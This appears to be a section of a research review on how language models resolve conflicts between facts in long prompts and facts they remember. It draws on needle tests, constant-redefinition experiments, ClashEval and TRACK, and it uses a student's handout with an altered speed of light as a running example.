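Fu and colleagues also designed a test, called the Hybrid needle test, in which memory helps the model find the text. They hide a sentence such as "The favorite thing of Albert Camus is…" in a long run of essays and ask for the favourite thing of the person who wrote *The Stranger*. The model has to remember the author and then find the sentence about him. The book questions were all ones that both Mistral and Llama-3.1-8B had answered consistently from memory.

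When only one sentence is hidden in the document, a model can pass the test by looking for the only sentence about anyone's favourite thing. Fu and colleagues therefore added up to three sentences of the same form about other authors. Llama-3.1-70B scored 95.7 without them and 71.8 with three. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, which they tested on prompts of up to about a million tokens, fell from 60.1 to 42.9. The added sentences made no difference in an ordinary needle test, where the question contains the name the model has to look for.

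Larger models did better in the Qwen2.5 family but hardly better in the Llama 3.1 family, which Fu and colleagues take as a sign that Llama uses its memory poorly in long prompts. The evidence for this is thin. Each model was tested at 40 prompt lengths and 10 positions, but the score for Llama-3.1-70B is based on only two book questions, and the score for the 8B model on five. With so few questions, one awkward author or title could change the average considerably.

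The limit on reply length also affected the scores. When there was only one hidden sentence, the 14B and 72B Qwen models often began by denying that the text contained the information, then gave it. With a limit of 32 tokens, these replies ended before reaching the answer, so both models scored below the 7B model.

The test shows that some models have trouble combining a remembered fact with a fact from a long text. It provides little evidence about override, because nothing in the text contradicts the remembered fact.

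### Older evidence

Researchers had noticed links between length and memory before I-WhoQA, usually while studying something else. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer. The models did best when that passage came first or last and worst when it was in the middle. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 88.3% of questions correctly when it received only the right passage and 56.1% when it received no passages. With 20 or 30 passages and the right one in the worst position, it scored lower than with no passages.

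This result is evidence against models going back to memory, although people sometimes cite it as an example of that. If GPT-3.5-Turbo had answered from memory whenever it missed the passage containing the answer, it should have scored at least about as well as it did with no passages, but it scored lower. On some questions it must have known the answer and given a different reply, or none, because of the other passages. The prompt told it to use only the search results, which may explain some of this. The other passages were also chosen to be relevant to the question, so they offered plausible wrong answers. Even with 30 passages, the prompt was only about 6,000 tokens long, which is short by today's standards.

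A drift towards memory does appear at much greater lengths. In *RULER*, Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested 17 models on 13 tasks with prompts of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. All had advertised context windows of at least 32,000 tokens, but only half performed satisfactorily at that length. The researchers also examined one model, Yi-34B, more closely, using prompts of up to 256,000 tokens. As they added more distracting paragraphs to ordinary reading questions, its accuracy fell towards its score without any documents. Some of its replies were unrelated to the question, and some were the same as the answers it gave without documents.

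*RULER* gives a clearer example of an answer from memory. One task asks for the most common words in a long list. Mistral-7B sometimes answered with words such as "the" and "a", which are common in English but weren't the most common in the list. On the same task, Yi copied over 80% of its output at 128,000 tokens from a worked example at the start of the prompt, which it didn't do with short prompts. Longer prompts therefore led to more answers from memory in some cases and more blind copying from the text in others. Both are what one would expect from models that have lost track of the relevant material, which again suggests that memory is a fallback.

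The best older evidence for something closer to override is a needle study, *LLM In-Context Recall is Prompt Dependent* (Machlab, 2024), which hid three different sentences in essays by the investor Paul Graham. In one, the best thing to do in San Francisco was to eat a sandwich and sit in Dolores Park on a sunny day. Another made the same recommendation for an invented town, Thornfield Hollow, with an invented park. The third was about an invented company. GPT-4 Turbo's recall scores were 100% for the company sentence, 93.7% for Thornfield Hollow and 68.2% for San Francisco.

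When asked about San Francisco, GPT-4 Turbo failed more often beyond 32,000 tokens, except when the answer was at the very top or bottom of the text. Instead of the sandwich mentioned in the text, it recommended the Golden Gate Bridge, Fisherman's Wharf and Alcatraz, despite an instruction to use only the provided information. It scored 68.2%, but replies were graded from 1 to 5, so a completely wrong one still earned 20%. If every reply had been either perfect or completely wrong, that score would mean about 60% were right.

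The Thornfield Hollow test controls for how hard the sentence is to find, since it used the same lengths, positions and sentence form. GPT-4 Turbo made only scattered errors on it, so difficulty finding a sentence at that depth can't easily explain all the errors about San Francisco. But an invented name may stand out more in a set of essays than a real city's name does, which would make the control too easy. Most people would also consider the best thing to do in a city a matter of opinion rather than a fact they could look up in a text.

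The other eight models in the study don't show much of this effect. Mistral-7B v0.2 scored 94.8% on Thornfield Hollow and 90.5% on San Francisco, and both versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo lost less than a point. Llama 2 13B did better on the real city, with 97.4% against 94.1%. Machlab's explanation, that training data interferes with recall from the prompt, rests mainly on GPT-4 Turbo, which was also the only one of the nine with a 128,000-token window. The study therefore can't show whether the others would have behaved the same way at those lengths.

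### Padding and evidence

A long handout might have 300 pages on lenses and only one line about the speed of light, or it might state the altered value in every chapter and use it in dozens of calculations. Only the second handout's extra pages add evidence for the altered value, so there is no reason to expect extra length to have the same effect on the model's answer in both cases.

Padding alone may have very little effect. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) tested retrieval of sentences that assign a four-digit code to a noun, such as "The secret code of the river is 4821." Random numbers, random words or a repeated sentence filled the rest of the prompt. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, found 96% to 100% of the codes at every length from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. When other sentences of the same form as the target replaced this filler, accuracy dropped to between 11% and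 21%.

That drop is less alarming than it sounds, because some of the added sentences gave the river a different code, about 50 of them on average at 32,000 tokens, and the model had no way to tell which code the tester wanted. In prompts of up to about 2,000 tokens, some texts happened to contain no conflicting code, and on those the five models that Liu tested scored 97% to 100%. The result with neutral filler is more useful here because it shows that distance alone needn't stop even a tiny model from finding a sentence. The task was easy, though, because the prompt ended with the opening words of the sentence to be found. The codes were also random, so the model had no remembered answer to give in place of the one in the text.

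Chroma's *Context Rot* evaluation presented the more familiar argument that models get worse as inputs grow, but Liu points out that it and similar studies change length and content at the same time. Liu's explanation is that rival statements compete with the right one for attention, the mechanism by which a model weights earlier tokens.

Fouilhé and colleagues did use facts that models remember. They put a false statement about a country's capital in the prompt, followed by 128 tokens of text about plant cells and then the question. The effect of this padding varied widely between models. Pythia-2.8B gave the document's answer 29% of the time without the padding and 93% with it. The share fell by 39 points for the 3B base version of Ministral-3 and by 28 for Qwen3-4B, but rose by 18 for Qwen3-1.7B, a model from the same family. If a short paragraph of biology can move models this far in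 either direction, a rising curve from two models doesn't establish a general law about length. This study can't rule one out either, because its prompts never went much beyond 1,000 tokens.

Adding a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated the false claim increased document answers on all 31 models, by a median of 19 points. Repeating the bare statement also helped. With two copies instead of one, every Pythia model chose the document answer 85% to 97% of the time.

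An earlier result seems to show the same thing with much more text. In *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022) tested Fusion-in-Decoder, a question-answering system that reads up to 100 retrieved passages at once. For questions the system had answered correctly, they replaced the answer in every passage that mentioned it. With 100 passages, the memorisation ratio was 3.6% on one dataset and 8.5% on another, compared with the 27% Longpre and colleagues had found with a single passage.

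Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference to the volume of evidence. But Chen and colleagues separately varied the number of passages in training and at answer time, and their results suggest a different explanation. The table gives the memorisation ratio in percent.

| Passages in training | Passages at answer time | NaturalQuestions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 14.1 | 34.8 |
| 5 | 1 | 4.2 | 16.5 |
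| 5 | 5 | 4.8 | 16.9 |
| 20 | 1 | 1.6 | 13.6 |
| 20 | 20 | 2.0 | 14.5 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.4 | 9.1 |
| 50 | 50 | 2.1 | 10.6 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| 100 | 100 | 3.6 | 8.5 |

With the same training, giving a system more passages at answer time slightly increased memory answers in seven of the eight comparisons, but training made the large difference. A system trained on 100 passages per question hardly ever gave a memory answer on NaturalQuestions, even when it received only one passage. When Chen and colleagues trained the system on one passage per question, that passage contained the answer only about half the time, so the system had to learn to answer the other questions without it. With 100 passages, the answer was there 89% of the time, so the system could usually copy it from the text.

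The many passages also had to agree. When Chen and colleagues altered a random half of the passages that contained the answer, the system gave the original answer 52% of the time and the new one 25% of the time on NaturalQuestions. On TriviaQA, the figures were 59% and 15%. They conclude that the system used its memory to choose between the conflicting answers. A real handout could easily contain such a conflict. If one page gives the speed of light as 2.3 × 10^8 metres per second and another gives the travel time of sunlight to Earth as a little over eight minutes, the second page supports the value in the model's memory.

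Fusion-in-Decoder is a small system that predates the chatbot era, and Chen and colleagues warn that models with much richer memories may behave differently. Their result could still be tested on a current model. If it holds, restating the altered value throughout a long document should reduce answers from memory, while adding the same number of unrelated pages should not.

### Current models

Plain retrieval from long prompts has improved greatly since *RULER*. *Facts as First Class Objects* (March 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with between 10 and 7,000 facts in the prompt. The model answered every question correctly in the main run, even at about 195,000 tokens, or 97.5% of its context window. Its lowest score in repeat runs was 97%. It also made no errors on 1,000 facts about genes and drugs written to be easily confused, many of which differed only in the name of a mutation. Anthropic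 has released newer models since then, so a wrong answer is now less likely than in 2024 to be the result of a model missing a single sentence in 200,000 tokens.

The rise that Fu and colleagues found should therefore be much smaller in current models if it was mostly fallback, but better retrieval needn't have helped if it was mostly override. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the experiment on current models. The conflict tests on recent models use short texts: a single sentence in Jeripity Venkata's study, which included GPT-5.5, and about a page in *MemoReason*. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (November 2026) carefully establishes what each of five models remembers, using five closed-book samples per question, but then puts only one conflicting passage before the question. Adding padding to any of these tests, along with an unfamiliar fact to measure how well the model searches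 the text, would be enough to settle the question.

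## Why are constants and famous values so hard to displace?

A model that has just read a changed constant can usually repeat it. Mistakes are more common when the model has to calculate with the new value, especially if the question doesn't name the constant. The most direct evidence is in *Pitfalls of Scale* (Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025). The researchers told language models to use new values for well-known constants, then asked questions whose answers depended on those values. They tested 18 models for the preprint and added Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the only one of the 19 released in 2025, for the published version.

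### Redefining the speed of light

Each prompt contained an instruction such as "Redefine π as 500" followed by a question, with no long document to search. The 15 constants included π, the speed of light, Avogadro's number, zero and infinity, and each had five new values. Three were numbers: one near the true value, one far from it and one absurd, often negative. The other two redefined the constant as a different constant, such as the speed of light as the elementary charge (the electric charge of a proton).

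The questions had three levels of difficulty. For most constants, the easy question asked for the first digit, the middle one required a simple calculation, and the hard one took several steps. For the speed of light, the questions asked how far light travels in one second, how long it takes to travel 100 million kilometres, and how much energy is equivalent to 8 grams of mass. The right answers depend on the value in the prompt.

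| Value of c | Distance in 1 second | Time for 100 million km | Energy of 8 g |
|---|---|---|---|
| True: 299,792,458 m/s | 299,792 km | 334 s | 7.2 × 10^14 J |
| Near: 2.3 × 10^8 m/s | 230,000 km | 435 s | 4.2 × 10^14 J |
| Far: 10 m/s | 10 m | 10^10 s | 0.8 J |
| Absurd: −4 × 10^8 m/s | −400,000 km | −250 s | 1.3 × 10^15 J |
| Swap: elementary charge, 1.6 × 10^−19 | 1.6 × 10^−19 m | 6.2 × 10^29 s | 2.1 × 10^−40 J |

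The near value is the one in the student's handout. The energies come from E = mc², with 8 grams written as 0.008 kilograms:

0.008 × (2.3 × 10^8)² = 4.2 × 10^14 J

0.008 × (2.998 × 10^8)² = 7.2 × 10^14 J

The result therefore shows which speed the model used, even if it made a mistake in the calculation. For example, if the model doesn't convert grams to kilograms, it gets 4.2 × 10^17, which still comes from the handout's speed.

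Stringli and colleagues call an answer anchored if it was right before the redefinition and is wrong after it. With c set to 2.3 × 10^8, the anchored answer to the energy question is 7.2 × 10^14 joules. An anchored answer is a memory answer in this report's sense, even if the model calculated it from a remembered value instead of remembering the result.

The table shows how many answers out of 15 were anchored when the models could answer freely and had no worked examples. The last column shows how many hard questions each model answered correctly with the true values.

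| Model | Absurd value: easy / middle / hard | Distant swap: easy / middle / hard | Hard, true values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0 / 0 / 2 | 3 / 4 / 3 | 8 |
| Llama 70B | 1 / 0 / 2 | 5 / 2 / 5 | 12 |
| Llama 405B | 0 / 0 / 4 | 4 / 1 / 8 | 11 |
| Mistral 7B | 5 / 5 / 4 | 5 / 2 / 4 | 5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 5 / 4 / 3 | 4 / 6 / 7 | 10 |
| Mistral Large | 5 / 4 / 8 | 10 / 7 / 11 | 8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2 / 1 / 5 | 7 / 3 / 8 | 12 |
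| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 / 0 / 2 | 5 / 3 / 9 | 13 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 / 0 / 2 | 5 / 1 / 6 | 14 |

Every model gave some anchored answers, and swaps usually produced more of them than absurd numbers did. Stringli and colleagues suggest that naming a second constant triggers the model's memory of both, but they didn't test this. Unlike the handout, a swap such as "Redefine c as the elementary charge" contains no number, so the model has to get even the new value from memory. The results for absurd numbers are therefore a better guide to what happens when a document gives a different value.

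Some anchored answers to the hard questions are also defensible. The hard question about π was "What is the Earth's surface area?" A model may remember the area without calculating it, and redefining π doesn't change the size of the planet. The diagonal of a square with sides of 5 units also stays the same length if a prompt redefines √2. There are only 15 questions, so each is worth 6.7 percentage points, and two like these can shift a score by 13 points.

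Asking the models to reason step by step didn't reliably reduce anchoring on the constants. Worked examples of redefinitions helped more. On the hard questions with distant swaps, half the models had their lowest anchoring rate when given these examples. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's extended thinking mode, which generates a long chain of reasoning before the answer, made little difference.

### The effect of model size

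The study's best-known result is that larger models gave more anchored answers. On the hard questions with distant swaps, the share of anchored answers rose from 20% for Llama 8B to 33% for Llama 70B and 53% for Llama 405B. When the models chose from four options, one of which was the anchored answer, the share rose from 20% to 73% and then 93%. In the Mistral family, the share in free answers rose similarly, from 27% to 47% to 73%.

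The free-answer percentages for Llama represent 3, 5 and 8 replies. With so few replies, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 48% for the smallest model and from about 27% to 79% for the largest. The trend also depends on the question, since Llama's anchored answers fell from 4 to 2 to 1 on middle-level questions with the same swaps.

Part of the rise probably comes from larger models knowing more physics. A model that can't work out the energy of 8 grams with the true speed of light is unlikely to give the anchored answer when the speed changes. With true values, Llama 8B got 8 of the hard questions right, the 70B model 12 and the 405B model 11. Dividing each model's number of anchored answers by its number of correct answers gives 38%, 42% and 73%. By this rough measure, knowledge explains most of the difference between the two smaller models but not the jump to the largest.

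Refusals also explain some of the difference. Llama 8B refused to answer four of the hard swapped questions, and a refusal can't count as an anchored answer. Excluding refusals, the three shares are 27%, 36% and 57%.

The replies were also noisy. Mistral Large answered only 8 of the hard questions correctly with the true values, but it gave 11 anchored answers when the values were swapped. So for at least three questions, it gave the ordinary correct answer only after the prompt told it to use a different value.

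Stringli and colleagues repeated the experiment with 16 units of measure, for example by redefining a minute as 100 seconds. The models gave fewer anchored answers, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave none for the far and absurd values without worked examples. The researchers report the same trend with model size for units, but their figures for free answers don't show it. On hard questions with absurd values, the three Llama models gave 4, 2 and 4 anchored answers out of 16, from smallest to largest, and the three Mistral models gave 5, 5 and 2.

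Fouilhé and colleagues tested many more facts and provide better evidence for a size effect. Across their 31 models and six kinds of fact, larger models gave the memory answer more often, with a rank correlation of 0.53 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). But larger models also recalled more of the facts when the prompt contained no false statement. The smallest Pythia model recalled 13% of them and the largest 53%. Changing the wording from a plain question to a sentence beginning "Of course" shifted Qwen3-14B's share of memory answers by 95 percentage points, which is probably more than any difference in size would.

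In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026), larger models generally followed their input more closely when turning short database entries into sentences, a task that doesn't require recall or calculation. This suggests that size increases memory answers mainly where the model has a competing answer and the task prompts the model to produce it. A larger model can store more facts that compete with the document and still be better at copying from it.

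### Repeating a value and calculating with it

Suppose the student asks two questions about the handout: "What value does it give for the speed of light?" and "Using that value, what is the energy equivalent of 8 grams?" A model could answer the first correctly and still answer the second with 7.2 × 10^14 joules, which relies on the remembered value. It may have learned c² ≈ 9 × 10^16 separately from c, or seen many solved problems that use it. Each step of a calculation is another point where a remembered value can replace the printed one.

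The redefinition results fit this account. With absurd values, Llama 405B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave no anchored answers to the easy and middle questions, but Llama gave four to the hard ones and Claude two. But the hard questions differ in wording as well as in the number of steps. "What is π multiplied by 3?" names the redefined constant, while "What is the Earth's surface area?" does not. An experimenter could separate these effects by asking for the energy equivalent of 8 grams of mass with and without the words "using the handout's speed of light".

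Kochelka and colleagues provide good evidence that recent models can repeat false statements faithfully. They took facts about Czech and Slovak subjects from Wikipedia, replaced names, dates and other details, and asked nine open models to write the entries up as sentences. On a scale from 1 to 5, faithfulness averaged 4.49 when the facts were true and 4.44 when they were altered. Even this small gap may come from the scoring, because the AI judge, Kimi K3, scored true statements higher than human annotators did, by more than the gap itself. With DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview as the judge, the gap would have been more than three times as large.

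Models still occasionally answered from memory. When an altered entry gave 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain, Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the true year, despite an instruction to preserve every value exactly. Such cases can be hard to see in an average score, but one wrong date can matter a lot to the person who asked for it.

Models seem to answer from memory more often when they have to calculate. *QuantiPhy* (2025), a test of models that take in images or video as well as text, supplied one physical value for a scene and asked the model to work out another from the video. In one experiment on 161 cases, the researchers multiplied the supplied value by factors from 0.001 to 700. The correct answer changed by the same factor, but the models' answers stayed near real-world values. Most models' scores fell by 80%, and the best model's by 70%. The video didn't change, however,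 so familiar objects on the screen, as well as memory, may have influenced the models' answers.

No one seems to have repeated the redefinition study on current models. The nearest test is *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026), which used Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model read everyday descriptions of a world with different physics, worked out its rules and used them to make predictions. In one world, force equals mass times velocity instead of mass times acceleration. An object there falls at a constant speed, so in twice the time it falls twice as far, not four times as far as it would in our world.

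Zhang looked for predictions that got the direction right but took the ratio from ordinary physics, such as "farther, by a factor of four". None of the 45 numerical predictions in this world had that error. In another world, where every measurable quantity shrinks by 1% per second, the models almost always got the direction right but often calculated the ratio from ordinary physics, and none of the 15 runs passed overall.

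Current models can therefore still revert to familiar physics mid-calculation, at least when the changed rule affects several areas of physics. But the models in Zhang's study had to infer the rules, so some errors may have come from inferring them incorrectly. A handout that gives a new speed of light should be easier to follow, because it states the change outright and leaves E = mc² as it was.

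### TRACK: correct updates in several steps

The changes in these experiments are all false, but Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested true ones in *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*. Their TRACK benchmark has 1,500 questions, divided equally among Wikidata questions, programming tasks and mathematics problems, and each question requires several facts. One example asks where the spouse of the UK prime minister was born. To find the right spouse, a model that still has Rishi Sunak as prime minister needs the update to Keir Starmer, who held the office when the researchers wrote the question.

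Feng and colleagues asked each model about every necessary fact ten times without help. They counted a fact as known if the model's most common reply was correct. They then gave the model the facts it lacked and asked the full question. The table shows the percentage of correct final answers without and with those facts.

| Model | Wikidata | Programming | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 33 → 34 | 29 → 27 | 40 → 40 |
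| Qwen3 1.7B | 17 → 91 | 24 → 26 | 59 → 58 |
| Qwen3 8B | 27 → 92 | 40 → 41 | 85 → 87 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 50 → 94 | 48 → 49 | 94 → 99 |

On the Wikidata questions, Qwen3 and GPT-4.1-mini used the updates well, while Llama gained almost nothing from them. The falls in this table are within the margin of error, although Feng and colleagues emphasise that supplying correct facts can make performance worse. Qwen3 1.7B did clearly worse when they supplied the missing facts for 500 questions at once. The share of Wikidata questions it answered correctly, with reasoning that included every necessary fact, fell from 84% to 22%. GPT-4.1-mini's share stayed at 71%.

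With the updates, Llama 3.2 11B answered 34% of the Wikidata questions correctly, but its reasoning included all the necessary facts for only 13%. Feng and colleagues explain that a model can follow an outdated fact and still reach the right answer by coincidence, for example if the spouses of the former and current presidents were born in the same place. The speed of light calculation avoids this problem because the two values give different energies.

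TRACK doesn't measure override directly. It counts a fact as missing both when the model remembers something false and when it has no stable answer, and its scores don't show which errors came from memory. The programming results in particular depend on much more than memory. OpenAI's o4-mini included all the necessary facts in 77% of its solutions, but only 41% of its solutions included them all and also worked.

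### ClashEval: the size of the change and the model's confidence

A document that gives the speed of light as 2.3 × 10^8 metres per second is wrong by about a quarter, while one that gives it as 10 metres per second is wrong by a factor of about 30 million. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested whether the size of a change affects whether a model answers from the document or from memory. The researchers wrote nearly 1,300 questions on subjects such as drug doses, Olympic records, news and historical dates, and altered the answer in the passage supplied with each question. They multiplied most numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10 and moved years by up to a century. They also changed names, sometimes slightly (Bob Green to Rob Greene) and sometimes comically (Bob Green to Blob Lawnface).

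Models followed the passage less often when its answer was farther from their own, and when they were more confident in their own answer. Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the average probability a model gave to the tokens of its closed-book answer. For every 10-point rise in that probability, the share of replies that followed the passage fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the kind of question. Going from no confidence to complete confidence would therefore lower that share by 10 to 45 points, but not necessarily to zero.

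When the model's memory was right and the passage was wrong, GPT-4o followed the passage 61% of the time and its memory 33% of the time. Claude 3 Opus followed the passage 31% of the time and its memory 59% of the time. When the passage was right and the memory was wrong, all six models gave the memory answer in 4% to 7% of cases. These models were all available by mid-2024, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

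Wu and colleagues asked about the world ("What is the Olympic record for Men's 100 metres?"), not about what a passage printed, so the results may not apply to the student's question. If they do, the handout's small change to the value should favour the document, while the model's near certainty about the speed of light should favour memory. ClashEval doesn't show which would matter more.

### Possible explanations

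Frequency in training is the best-supported explanation, though the evidence is mixed. The speed of light appears many times in a model's training data, and each repetition should strengthen the fact in the model's weights. Models seem to store facts largely in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Fouilhé and colleagues tested whether the capitals of frequently mentioned countries were harder to displace. They were in 17 of the 31 models, but there was no such relation in Qwen3-14B or Qwen3-32B. Perhaps models trained on enormous amounts of text learn even rare facts so well that extra repetition no longer matters. The researchers also estimated frequency from general word counts, which may not match the training data. Jeripity Venkata did find a link with popularity in models from 2026.

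Frequency alone also doesn't explain the results for units well. Texts must mention that a minute has 60 seconds at least as often as they give the Boltzmann constant, yet models gave fewer anchored answers for units. Stringli and colleagues suggest that unit values are used less often in calculations, which seems doubtful for minutes and kilograms. A simpler possible explanation is that most of the unit questions name the redefined unit, which makes the new value easier to connect with the question.

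A constant also has a single fixed form. Nearly every text that gives the exact speed of light in metres per second has the same nine digits, whereas texts about a city's population give many different figures. Once a model has generated "299", the remaining digits are therefore very easy to predict. This plausibly makes constants harder to displace, but these experiments didn't isolate the effect. A good test would compare equally common facts, some always written the same way and others with several accepted values or wordings.

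The effect of implausibility is better tested, and the results depend on the task. ClashEval found that larger changes to a fact made models less likely to follow the passage. But when Kochelka and colleagues asked models to classify their inputs as true, altered or fictional, the medium-sized models wrote slightly more faithful sentences for inputs they considered altered than for those they considered true (4.80 against 4.72). Even the best model classified only 54% of inputs correctly, so these labels are a rough measure of what a model would find implausible. A model that recognises a false statement doesn't necessarily change it. It is more likely to change it when asked for the truth than when asked only to restate the text.

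The last explanation is that models treat the changed value as a typing error. People expect an assistant to read "teh" as "the", and a physics student might want it to correct a misprinted exponent. The 1620 reply about the Battle of White Mountain looks like such a correction. But this explanation can't account for the redefinition results, because "Redefine π as 500" is plainly deliberate. Kochelka and colleagues also told the models to treat the entries as authoritative and not to correct them. The average faithfulness score barely changed, but most of the models already scored close to the maximum, which left little room for improvement.

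The handout could test this explanation better. One copy would print 2.3 × 10^8 without comment, and the other would add that the author had changed the speed of light for the exercise. If the note greatly reduced memory answers when the question asked for the printed value, many of those answers were probably attempted corrections. If the note made little difference on that question but the model still calculated 7.2 × 10^14 joules, it is more likely that the remembered value entered during the calculation.

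## Why do some studies find stubborn models and others obedient ones?

Two well-known experiments on context-memory conflict seem to contradict each other. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues found that question-answering models often ignored an edited passage and gave a memorised answer. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023), Xie, Zhang and colleagues found that larger models nearly always accepted a false passage if it was well written. In a May 2026 paper that tries to explain the disagreement, Jeripity Venkata reports that models answered from memory 47% of the time in the first experiment and from the document 96% of the time in the second.

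Neither number is a good summary. In the main results of the 2021 experiment, the share of answers that came from memory ranges from almost zero to 75%, depending on the data, and the 96% applies only to ChatGPT on one of two question sets. The experiments also used different kinds of false passage and, less obviously, different kinds of memory.

### Swapped names

Longpre and colleagues mainly tested T5, a Google model that predates chatbots. They fine-tuned it (trained it further) on Natural Questions, a set of search queries, giving it one retrieved passage per question. They then tested it on passages in which they had replaced the right answer with a different one.

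Editing a passage changes the answer but leaves other details that fit the old one. In one example, the guard at the gates of heaven changes from Saint Peter to Mary Quant, a British fashion designer, but the passage still calls the guard the keeper of the keys to the kingdom. When the researchers read a sample themselves, they picked the intended answer for 82% of edited passages and 91% of unedited ones.

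The models trained on Natural Questions gave the memory answer up to 20% of the time, and those trained on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, gave it up to 75% of the time. They rarely gave the new answer more than half the time. Many of the remaining replies matched neither answer.

Much of this memory came from the fine-tuning. The memorisation ratio was 29.5% on questions from the Natural Questions training set and 27.1% on new questions whose answers had appeared in training, but only 1.5% on new questions whose answers had not. The model may have had no remembered answer to many questions in the last group. Either way, when it answered from memory instead of the document, it mostly gave answers it had been fine-tuned on shortly before the test. Chatbots are not normally trained this way before someone asks them about a document.

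Model size probably mattered in this experiment for the same reason. The ratio on familiar questions rose from under 15% for the 60-million-weight version of T5 to at least 50% for the 11-billion-weight version, perhaps because the larger versions memorised more of the training answers. Absurd edits also led to more answers from memory. When a name or a place replaced a date or a number, the ratio on familiar questions was at least 83%.

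### Passages written from scratch

Xie and colleagues tested eight general-purpose models, including the March 2023 versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4, without fine-tuning them on the questions. They first asked each model to answer a question without a document and to write some background supporting its answer. They then chose a different answer and had ChatGPT write a passage supporting it. Another model checked that each passage supported its answer.

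The researchers also checked whether each model's memory was firm by giving the model its own background text and asking the question again. They dropped any question whose answer changed, which happened for 2% to 17% of the questions about people, places and creative works. In the main test, the models chose between the memory answer, the new answer and "uncertain".

One of these passages describes Néma, a town in Mauritania, as the capital of the Kingdom of France. It cites the government's official website and mentions the royal palace, but doesn't mention Paris. When both passages in the prompt supported the new answer, the memorisation ratio on PopQA, the set of questions about people, places and creative works, was 3.7% for ChatGPT, 8.9% for GPT-4 and 15.8% for Google's PaLM 2. Fluent passages were less effective with some models. On yes-or-no questions that required several facts,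 the ratios ranged from 2.6% for ChatGPT to 44.9% for Vicuna-7B, a small open model.

The most useful comparison comes from the researchers' own experiment, in which they also gave the same models name-swapped passages about PopQA questions. With these passages, the models often answered from memory, especially the three commercial ones. For example, when given a sentence that called London the capital of the USA and the home of the Washington Monument, ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C." The difference must come from the passages, since neither newer models nor different questions can explain it.

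It is less clear which property of the passages matters. The swapped passages were edited copies of the model's own background text and contained many clues to the old answer. The new passages were coherent, but they also repeated the false claim, cited sources and added details. An experimenter could separate these properties by testing a coherent passage that states the claim only once.

A handout with one altered number is more like a passage in which only the answer was swapped than one written from scratch to support a different answer, because the handout's other pages may still support the usual value.

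### When the remembered answer is also in the text

Models become harder to persuade when the prompt also contains support for what they remember. When Xie and colleagues supplied one passage supporting the remembered answer and one contradicting it, in random order, four models in their experiment had memorisation ratios between 43% and 62% on PopQA. An impartial reader who believed each passage half the time would have a ratio of 50%, though the researchers call the result confirmation bias.

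Other results are better evidence of a bias. GPT-4 gave the memory answer about half the time even when two passages contradicted it and only one supported it, and its ratio reached 80% on the most popular subjects. In another test, ChatGPT received one passage that supported its memory and one that contradicted it. Replacing the contradicting passage with a bare answer, without any explanation, reduced the share of replies that followed it from 57% to 19%. Doing the same to the supporting passage made almost no difference.

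The order of the passages had no consistent effect across models. Llama 2 7B had a memorisation ratio of 33% when the passage supporting its memory came first and 83% when it came last. PaLM 2 also followed the later passage more often, ChatGPT followed the earlier one slightly more often, and order hardly affected GPT-4.

In practice, the document is often right where the model's memory is wrong. Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues tested this case with unedited passages in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (2024). They first asked Llama 2 and Mistral models questions from six datasets without supplying a passage, and kept the questions where the model's answer was wrong and contradicted the passage. They then asked those questions again with the passage supplied.

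The three models in the main results repeated their wrong answer in 0.1% to 6.2% of cases, depending on the dataset, close to the 4% to 7% that *ClashEval* found when the passage was right and the model's memory was wrong. Misreading was a much bigger problem. On average, Llama 2 7B kept its old answer 1.6% of the time but gave a new wrong answer 21% of the time. These figures are weak evidence about how models treat facts they know well, such as the speed of light, because a wrong closed-book answer is often a guess, and a guess should be easier to displace.

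In the few cases where a model kept its remembered answer, the passage was more likely than usual to mention that answer. For example, one question asked for the main performer at a Super Bowl halftime show. The passage named Coldplay as the headliner and Beyoncé as a guest, and the model kept its remembered answer, Beyoncé. When Llama 2 7B kept a wrong answer, that answer appeared in the passage in 32% to 88% of cases, depending on the dataset, compared with 5% to 28% of cases overall. Its presence made the model 4 to 11 percentage points more likely to keep it.

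Some of these replies may be misreadings, since a model that misunderstands who headlined the show could easily pick Beyoncé from the passage. To test this, Kortukov and colleagues blanked out part of the remembered answer in the passages. The models then kept that answer slightly less often, but they didn't get more questions right. Adding the remembered answer after the passage, under the label "Unrelated text", had a larger effect. On SQuAD, it raised the share of replies in which Llama 2 7B kept its wrong answer from 0.4% to 12%.

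A model might repeat a wrong answer placed next to the question even if it had never remembered that answer, so a fair comparison would also add wrong answers that the model hadn't given. Still, the result suggests a risk for the student if an appendix to the handout lists the accepted speed of light, because the model can then find 299,792,458 in the text as well as in its memory.

### Giving an answer first

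The prompt can also contain an answer the model gave earlier in the conversation. Jeripity Venkata argues that researchers have mixed up three situations: a document on its own, a document that competes with an answer the model has already given, and a task that specifies which source to use.

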